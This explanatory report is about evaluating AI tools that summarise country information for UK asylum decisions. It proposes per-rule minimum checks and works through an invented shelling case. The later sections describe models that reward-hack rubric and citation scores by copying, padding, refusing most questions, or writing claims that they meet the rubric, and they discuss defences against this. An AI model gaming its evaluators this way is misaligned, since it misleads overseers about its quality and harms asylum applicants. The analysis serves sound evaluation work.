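Without knowing how users react to faulty answers, an evaluator cannot work out a tool's accuracy from their satisfaction. Let *a* be the share of answers that are accurate, *s* the share of accurate answers that satisfy users, and *t* the share of faulty answers that satisfy them anyway. Then:

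overall satisfaction = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *t*

If users are satisfied with 70% of faulty answers, an overall satisfaction rate of 82% could mean that 80% of answers are accurate and users are satisfied with 85% of those. It could also mean that only half the answers are accurate and users are satisfied with 94% of those. The Home Office could have told these cases apart by having specialists check a random sample of answers against the country notes.

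Self-reported confidence can still show whether staff are likely to keep using a tool, and specialists can use staff complaints to find weak answers. High confidence may be a warning if it leads people to stop opening the notes. The Home Office says the tool's design requires decision-makers to consult the full note, but it gives no figures on how often they did. About 25 of the 37 minutes saved came while they were writing decisions, and it would help to know whether they spent less time looking for the right note or less time reading it.

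A correct summary of a country note can also repeat the note's faults. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper from a digital-rights group that campaigns against these tools, points out that policy search makes "summaries of summaries". If the tool cites a note that cites a newspaper, the caseworker is two steps from the newspaper and perhaps four from a witness. If the tool summarised the Colombia note, it could repeat a claim from an invented source while correctly citing the note.

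COI rules are meant to keep evidence separate from risk assessment, and a tool that combined the two parts of a note in one paragraph would also undo that separation. An evaluator could test for this by asking the tool about conditions in a country and checking whether it labels any sentence taken from the assessment as such.

The same paper claims that policy search lacked source references in the pilot, but the Home Office evaluation, which covers both tools, reports that problem only for the interview summariser.

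### What has happened since the rollout

The Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers the policy search tool from July 2025 and the interview summariser from April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies the model behind both as GPT-4o. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, notes that no published government document names the model. GPT-4o dates from 2024. A newer model might make fewer errors, but changing models would also make the pilot results less relevant.

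Ministers initially defended the tools with the pilot evidence. When an MP asked about error rates, Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, repeated the 9% figure for interview summaries in a written parliamentary answer but gave none for policy search (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). He added that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had reviewed and agreed the methods.

Specialists have since checked 203 live interview summaries, passing 139 and failing 45 (22%). If the sample was random, the true failure rate is probably between about 17% and 28%. Of 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the 203 are about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases between April and July.

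Open Rights Group emphasises that the 22% failure rate in live use is higher than the pilot's 9%, but the two tests differ. In the pilot, specialists rejected summaries for inaccuracies or missing information. In live use, Illingworth found, a summary fails if specialists consider it no use for getting an overview of the case, or score it 2 or below for consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the most important facts are missing, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. An accurate but unhelpful summary could therefore fail, while one that omitted a threat to the applicant's life could pass. The 22% rate is a reason for concern, but it does not show that the tool has become less accurate since the pilot.

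Policy search has no comparable figure. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that expert testing was continuing with the team that writes the country notes. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped. Open Rights Group found no quality control on the text the tool generates. Policy search is the only one of the two tools that summarises country information, and it appears to be checked less than the other.

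Open Rights Group also objects that the Home Office has no plans for an independent audit and does not tell applicants when it uses AI on their cases. EIN reported that a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* recommends that the advisory group on country information consider AI summaries as well as the notes. This is sensible because the advisory group's reviewers already know how to find faults in the source material.

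Ministers have answered some of the other objections. Norris acknowledged that policy search had no standard operating procedure, but said that caseworkers had received comprehensive training before its introduction. Asked whether the ministry had used the government's February 2025 guidance on AI, he replied that the pilots predated it, which is true, but both rollouts came later. He also gave a more general assurance that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a case before deciding it. This requirement protects applicants only if caseworkers follow it, and a tool that saves them time makes it tempting to read less.

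Outsiders have had trouble checking these assurances. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled that the Home Office could withhold information about the pilot evaluation, in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The Home Office does not appear to have published a later evaluation of either tool. In October it told WIRED that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector had also asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for the next year's inspections.

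Betty de G. (2026), in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*, describes the asylum appeal of a Moroccan woman who said she had fled a forced marriage. The Home Office had refused asylum to her and her child in a letter that relied on a country note supposedly showing that Morocco was safe for her. The note's existence could not be confirmed from the public record or by the Home Office's own country team. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, the judge thought the references had "hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence". Nobody has established which tool, if any, the caseworker used, so the case is not evidence against policy search. Looking for the note before sending the letter would have revealed the problem.

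### How the EU AI Act classes such tools

The AI Act does not govern the Home Office's work in the UK, but asylum authorities in the EU would have to consider it before using similar tools. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that help authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. A listed system can be exempt from this classification under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. ACCORD explains that the possible grounds include performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has completed, or only preparing for an assessment.

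The Home Office describes the purpose of policy search as providing "the policy basis for decisions", so it is hard to argue that the tool only prepares for an assessment and has no material influence, even though a caseworker still makes the decision. The same argument is hard to make for the interview summariser, because an omission may change what the caseworker notices in the transcript. ACCORD doubts that the exception would apply, given the fundamental rights at stake in asylum cases. The argument is stronger for a tool that only helps a COI researcher find or translate documents, because it is further from any individual claim.

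Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and data, document their systems, allow for human oversight and undergo a conformity assessment. They must also have a quality-management system and register the tool in an EU database. When ACCORD wrote in February 2026, these duties were due to take effect that August, but the European Commission had missed its deadline for issuing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

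None of the duties that ACCORD lists covers how many independent sources support a claim or how a summary should handle a government's denial. An authority that wants those protections would have to write the COI rules into its own quality checks, set a threshold for each rule, and require the supplier to meet them before caseworkers use the tool.

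## One summary tested against all the rules

The full specification has 13 rules. The table assumes the model works from a fixed set of documents. If it searches the web, the assessor also needs the search record. Before any model writes a summary, people who know the subject draw a map of where each document got each claim. They also list the dubious sources, material contradictions and required facts.

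| Rule | Inputs | Check | Who judges | Nearest existing evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation support | Summary, cited passages | Every statement about the country has citations that together support it, and each citation contributes or is marked as an example | Model judge, then a person | Citation recall and precision |
| Origin | Summary, map of origins | Each citation leads to the earliest source the writer could have used | Software, using the map | None |
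| Inference | Summary, cited passages | Anything that no single source states has a label, cites its premises and follows from them | Model judge, then a person | Grounding tests |
| Opinion | Summary, cited passages | The text attributes opinions to their sources and draws no legal conclusions | Model judge, then a person | Journalists' grading of opinion and fact |
| Range | Summary, all documents | The summary uses every kind of source with relevant information or explains the omission | Person | None |
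| Description | Summary, sources, list of dubious sources | Little-known and anonymous sources have descriptions, and warnings stand next to dubious claims | Person | Journalists' grading of sourcing |
| Corroboration | Summary, map of origins | The summary implies no more independent sources than the map shows, and gives notice if there is only one | Person | LaunderBench |
| Contradictions | Summary, list of contradictions | Each one appears with both accounts together, attributed, and with reasons to trust or doubt them | Model judge, then a person | Tests of whether answers report conflicts |
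| Weight | Summary, all documents | People who read only the summary reach about the same estimates as people who read everything | Two groups of readers | Tests of political even-handedness, loosely |
| Required facts | Summary, list of facts | Every fact on the list is in the summary | Model judge, then a person | Coverage tests |
| Gaps | Summary, all documents | The summary reports each unanswered core question and where the model looked | Person | Abstention tests |
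| Dates | Summary, cited sources | Each time-sensitive fact has the date when it was true | Model judge, then a person | None |
| Superseded facts | Summary, all documents | The newest information appears as current and anything older as past | Person | Tests with outdated search results |

An assessor can check the rules on citation support, inference, opinion and dates with only the summary and its sources. Checking the other nine rules requires material that a citation checker doesn't have. The map and lists are slow to prepare, but the evaluator prepares them once for each set of documents and can reuse them to test every tool.

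A model judge can do the first check on several rules, but not the final one. According to Gao and colleagues, the software in the ALCE benchmark detected only 82% of insufficient citations. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adds that a sentence typically contains several claims, which makes its support harder to evaluate than that of a single claim. Assessors should therefore split sentences into individual claims before checking them.

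The test in *GRACE* (2026) is close to the COI rule on gaps in the evidence. It marks an answer as wrong if the model fails to signal that the evidence is insufficient, even if it guesses correctly. But the test does not check whether the answer names the sources consulted.

### An invented attack

The town of Tolmar and the six documents below are invented. The question is what happened at the Tolmar market on 4 March 2026 and who died.

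| Document | Author and date | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | News agency, 4 March | "Twelve people died when shells hit the market in Tolmar today, the town's hospital said." |
| B | Newspaper, 5 March | Reprints A and credits the agency |
| C | Another newspaper, 5 March | Reprints A and credits the agency |
| D | Ministry of defence, 6 March | "The army shelled a group of insurgents in the Tolmar market on 4 March. All of the dead were fighters." |
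| E | Insurgents, 6 March | "The army shelled the Tolmar market on 4 March. All of the dead were civilians." |
| F | Human-rights group, 20 May | "We visited Tolmar in April. Hospital and burial records name 19 dead: 12 who died on 4 March and seven who died later of their injuries. Six were children. We interviewed relatives of all 19 and found no evidence that any were fighters. In earlier attacks, the army called dead civilians fighters and the insurgents hid their losses. The army closed the town to journalists on 5 March." |

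On 1 June, a model writes this summary:

1. Shells hit the market in Tolmar on 4 March 2026 (A).
2. Three news organisations reported that 12 people had died that day (A, B, C).
3. The ministry of defence confirmed that the army had fired the shells (D).
4. A human-rights group that visited the town in April found that six of the dead were children (F).
5. The insurgents, who hid their losses in earlier attacks, described all of the dead as civilians (E, F).

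Every sentence is true to its sources, so the summary passes a grounding test. It also scores 100% for citation recall and precision. The second sentence needs all three citations because it gives a count of three organisations, and the last needs both of its citations because neither document supports the whole sentence.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Citation support | Pass | All five sentences and all eight citations pass |
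| Origin | Fail | Two of the eight citations lead to reprints of A |
| Inference | Pass | The summary groups sources but infers nothing new |
| Opinion | Pass | It attributes the insurgents' description of the dead |
| Range | Pass | It cites the media, the government, an NGO and the insurgents |
| Description | Pass | It introduces the human-rights group and warns about the insurgents |
| Corroboration | Fail | "Three news organisations" implies three accounts, but there is only one |
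| Contradictions | Fail | It leaves out the ministry's claim that the dead were fighters |
| Weight | Not scored | This needs real readers |
| Required facts | Fail | It leaves out the death toll of 19 |
| Gaps | Pass | The documents address both parts of the question |
| Dates | Pass | It dates the attack, the 12 deaths and the visit |
| Superseded facts | Fail | The only death toll it gives is the one from 4 March |

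The summary fails five rules because of three mistakes: it counts copies as separate reports, omits one side of a dispute and uses an old death toll. The old toll of 12 also makes the correct count of six dead children misleading, because readers will think half of the dead were children. The real share is six out of 19, or about a third.

The contradiction the summary leaves out could decide an asylum claim. Suppose an applicant's brother died in the market. If the army regards everyone who died there as an insurgent, it may suspect the family too. A caseworker who relied on the summary would not know about this risk, even though the summary cites the ministry's statement.

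A corrected version needs one more sentence:

1. The army shelled the market in Tolmar on 4 March 2026, according to both the ministry of defence and the insurgents (D, E).
2. The town's hospital told a news agency that day that 12 people had died (A).
3. A human-rights group that visited in April counted 19 dead from hospital and burial records, including six children and seven people who had died after 4 March (F).
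4. No other document gives a later count, and the army closed the town to journalists on 5 March (F).
5. The ministry described all of the dead as fighters and the insurgents described them as civilians, but in earlier attacks the army had called dead civilians fighters and the insurgents had hidden their losses (D, E, F).
6. The human-rights group interviewed relatives of all 19 and found no evidence that any were fighters (F).

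This version passes the 12 rules that an assessor can score without testing it on readers. The ministry and the insurgents are enemies, so their agreement that the army fired the shells is good corroboration. The agency and the human-rights group both relied on the same hospital, so the summary doesn't present one as confirming the other.

An automatic citation checker would probably give the corrected version a lower score. No passage can show that there is no later count, so the checker would reject the fourth sentence. Citation recall would then fall from 100% to 83%, and anyone who used it to choose between the two summaries would choose the worse one. The specification avoids this problem because it requires citations only for statements about the country and has a person check notices about the documents against the whole set.

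### Why an average hides a fatal fault

The original summary passes seven of the 12 scored rules, or 58%, which few people would accept. If the model corrected the death toll and stopped counting the copies but still left out the ministry's claim, the summary would pass 11 rules, or 92%. A summary whose only fault was citing a newspaper instead of the agency would also score 92%. The scores are the same even though the missing claim could leave someone without protection, while the newspaper citation would only waste a minute of a reader's time.

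Giving the contradiction rule more weight helps, but the model can still make up the lost points on other rules. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this with medical answers scored by a weighted sum of the criteria they met. Mentioning an item from the list of criteria without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria were grouped and all those in a group had to be met together, mentioning an item no longer raised the score, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8 points.

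Averages can also mislead buyers. The main score on Google's FACTS leaderboard is the average of four tests. In December 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranked just above Claude 4.5 Opus on that score, with 52.0% against 51.3%, but on the grounding test o3 scored 36% and Claude 62%. An authority that wanted to summarise supplied documents would have chosen the wrong model if it had looked only at the ranking. Cheng and colleagues themselves recommend analysing the four tests separately.

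The alternative is to set a minimum for each rule and reject any summary that falls below one of them. If *s*ᵢ is 1 when a summary meets the minimum for rule *i* and 0 when it does not, then:

accept = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

Because the scores are multiplied, a zero on any one rule makes the total zero. One of the four FACTS tests, which asks questions about images, already works like this. It counts an answer as accurate only if the answer covers the essential facts and contradicts none of the known ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 68% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 59%, but it did both in only 47%.

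Other designers limit the veto to the most important criteria. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole score to zero if an answer breaks any of a special set of constraints. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) is less strict. It checks grounding only after an answer has passed the main criteria, then deducts a point for each grounding failure, so enough points elsewhere could still make up for the loss.

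Small error rates compound when a summary must pass every rule. A model that passed each of 12 rules 95% of the time, independently, would pass all of them only 54% of the time. Similarly, if judges wrongly failed 5% of good summaries on each rule, they would reject 46% of faultless ones. A person should therefore check a failed summary before anyone discards it.

The EUAA tolerates information that falls short of some standards, but this tolerance applies to sources, so it does not rule out minimum conditions for summaries. A summary that uses such information still meets every minimum if it includes the required warning.

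The minimum doesn't have to be a perfect score on every rule. An evaluator could require 100% for citation support and contradictions, accept an occasional citation to a reprint, and leave weight to the assessors' comments if they can't agree on it. Separate scores for each rule are still useful for comparing tools and finding what to fix.

### What happens when models train on the score

The Tolmar summary was not written to beat the specification. When a developer has trained the model on the score, it is harder to tell whether a summary that passes still serves the purpose of the rules. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where the model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

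In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded the small model Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. That share rose from 87% to 99% because the model copied more, with the copied share of its text rising from 39% to 73%. Its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 and contained fewer of the correct facts.

Copying pays because copied sentences are rarely unsupported. If ρ is the share of sentences that a model copies, *s*_c the share of copied sentences that have support, and *s*_a the same share for sentences it writes itself, then:

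score = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a)

In one collection of human-labelled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. At those rates, a model that copied nothing would score 88% and one that copied everything would score 98%, although the second would be no more reliable when it wrote its own sentences.

Penalising copying caused other problems. The model refused 65% of questions, up from 6%, and 67% of its sentences were so empty that the question alone supported them. For example, it answered a question about a song with "The song was released".

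Pham and colleagues had more success when they rewarded models only for supported sentences that the models had written themselves and that added something to the question. Across four models and five collections of questions, the median error rate in such sentences fell by 38%, and the models wrote more of them. But the models also refused less often when the passages did not contain the answer. Using this method for COI summaries could therefore improve citation support but worsen the reporting of gaps.

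Rubrics lead to similar problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes training a model on the weighted sum of medical criteria. The model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctors' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped.

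Grouping the same criteria and requiring all criteria in a group to be met recovered about a third of the loss. This is some evidence for minimum conditions, but giving partial credit within groups worked about as well, and so did asking the judge for one overall score. In all three methods, no criterion earns points by itself. None of them restored the original score on the doctors' criteria.

Most criteria in such rubrics require something to be present. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these criteria carried 90% of the weight in the collections it examined. Judges from three model families preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the medical rubric, but judges from the same families preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they had no rubric. The trained model's answers were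 more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

The COI specification has the same weakness. A summary can meet at least six of its 13 rules (range, description, contradictions, required facts, gaps and dates) by adding text. A model trained on these rules might attach a warning to every source and report trivial disagreements, and the reader would miss the warning that mattered. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for cases where a judge accepts a generic statement in place of the required information. "Both sides have been accused of misreporting" would be such a statement in the Tolmar summary, because it gives no details of how the ministry misreports deaths.

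Models can also learn to persuade the judge. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one model on answers written with access to a science rubric, then on its own rubric scores. By the end, 75% of its answers contained language such as "The response meets the rubric criteria". One answer earned a perfect score even though it only described the derivation it was supposed to provide. When the same judge regraded those answers without crediting such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40. Another model, which had received feedback on its own attempts before the rubric training, used this language in fewer than 2% of its answers, so the problem depends partly on how developers train the model.

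A controlled experiment suggests that the judge's bias is a cause of reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for self-praise to a judge's scores. A model trained on health questions with this bonus scored 36 on a medical benchmark, compared with 47 for a model trained without it and 43 before training. Two of the eight combinations of bias and task they tried led to no reward hacking.

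Invented references may have a similar cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out to test this idea. It notes that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who does not check.

These experiments all concern other subjects, mostly medicine and science, and the trained models are much smaller than the best ones of late 2026. Nobody appears to have trained a model on COI rules and measured the result. But even without training a model, an authority that always buys the tool with the highest citation score may end up with the one that copies most. Pham and colleagues cite Liu, Zhang and Liang's 2023 study of AI search engines, in which more precise citations went with more copying and answers that people found less useful.

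### Keeping a pass meaningful

One defence is to keep the test documents secret, so that developers cannot train on them. FACTS keeps some of its questions private, and Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs the evaluations. COI organisations could do the same with invented cases like Tolmar. They couldn't keep the rules secret, because these are already public and applicants' lawyers need to know what a summary should contain.

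Secret questions are not enough if the judge is the same one used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and tested them on questions from other collections. On the medical questions, the score from the judge used in training kept rising, reaching 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31% and then fell. The evaluators would have missed this decline if they had changed only the questions.

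Yang and colleagues also tried randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step so that the model could not rely on any one of them. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when training used all the criteria. Unpredictable scoring reduced the gaming but did not stop it. Stronger judges also help, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a strong judge accepted some answers that did not meet the criteria, and a judge that applies a rubric correctly cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out.

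People therefore need to check some summaries themselves. *CiteEval* (2025) reports that an older automatic measure of citation recall correlated with human ratings at 0.23 at most, and it warns against relying too heavily on automated assessment, including its own. The checks should concentrate on summaries that the judge has passed, because those include any that successfully gamed it. If 5% of the passed summaries are bad, a person who rereads 60 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad summary.

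The judge can make this work easier by quoting the words that earn credit for each rule. Wang, Shi and colleagues required such quotations in their final grading and checked that they appeared in the answers. A judge that passes the Tolmar summary on contradictions should be able to quote the ministry's claim that the dead were fighters. A person can then see within seconds whether the quotation meets the rule.

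The evaluator can look for faults that no rule covers by extending the readers' trial for weight. Caseworkers would read the summary with a time limit and answer factual questions, such as how many people died and whether anyone disputes that they were civilians. If the summary passes every rule but the caseworkers give worse answers than people who read all the documents, the specification has missed something. This trial would also catch a "summary" that copied long reports almost word for word, because nobody could finish it in time.

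Finally, someone has to be responsible for the errors that remain. The EUAA takes responsibility for its reports and gives final approval to publish them, although its standard disclaimer denies responsibility for how anyone uses them. An authority that uses a summarising tool should name the office that approves the summaries, receives complaints and publishes corrections. That office may prefer to defend a good score, so applicants and their lawyers need access to the summary and its sources. If the office confirms an error like the missing claim about the Tolmar dead, it should find every decision that relied on the summary and have a caseworker review each one.
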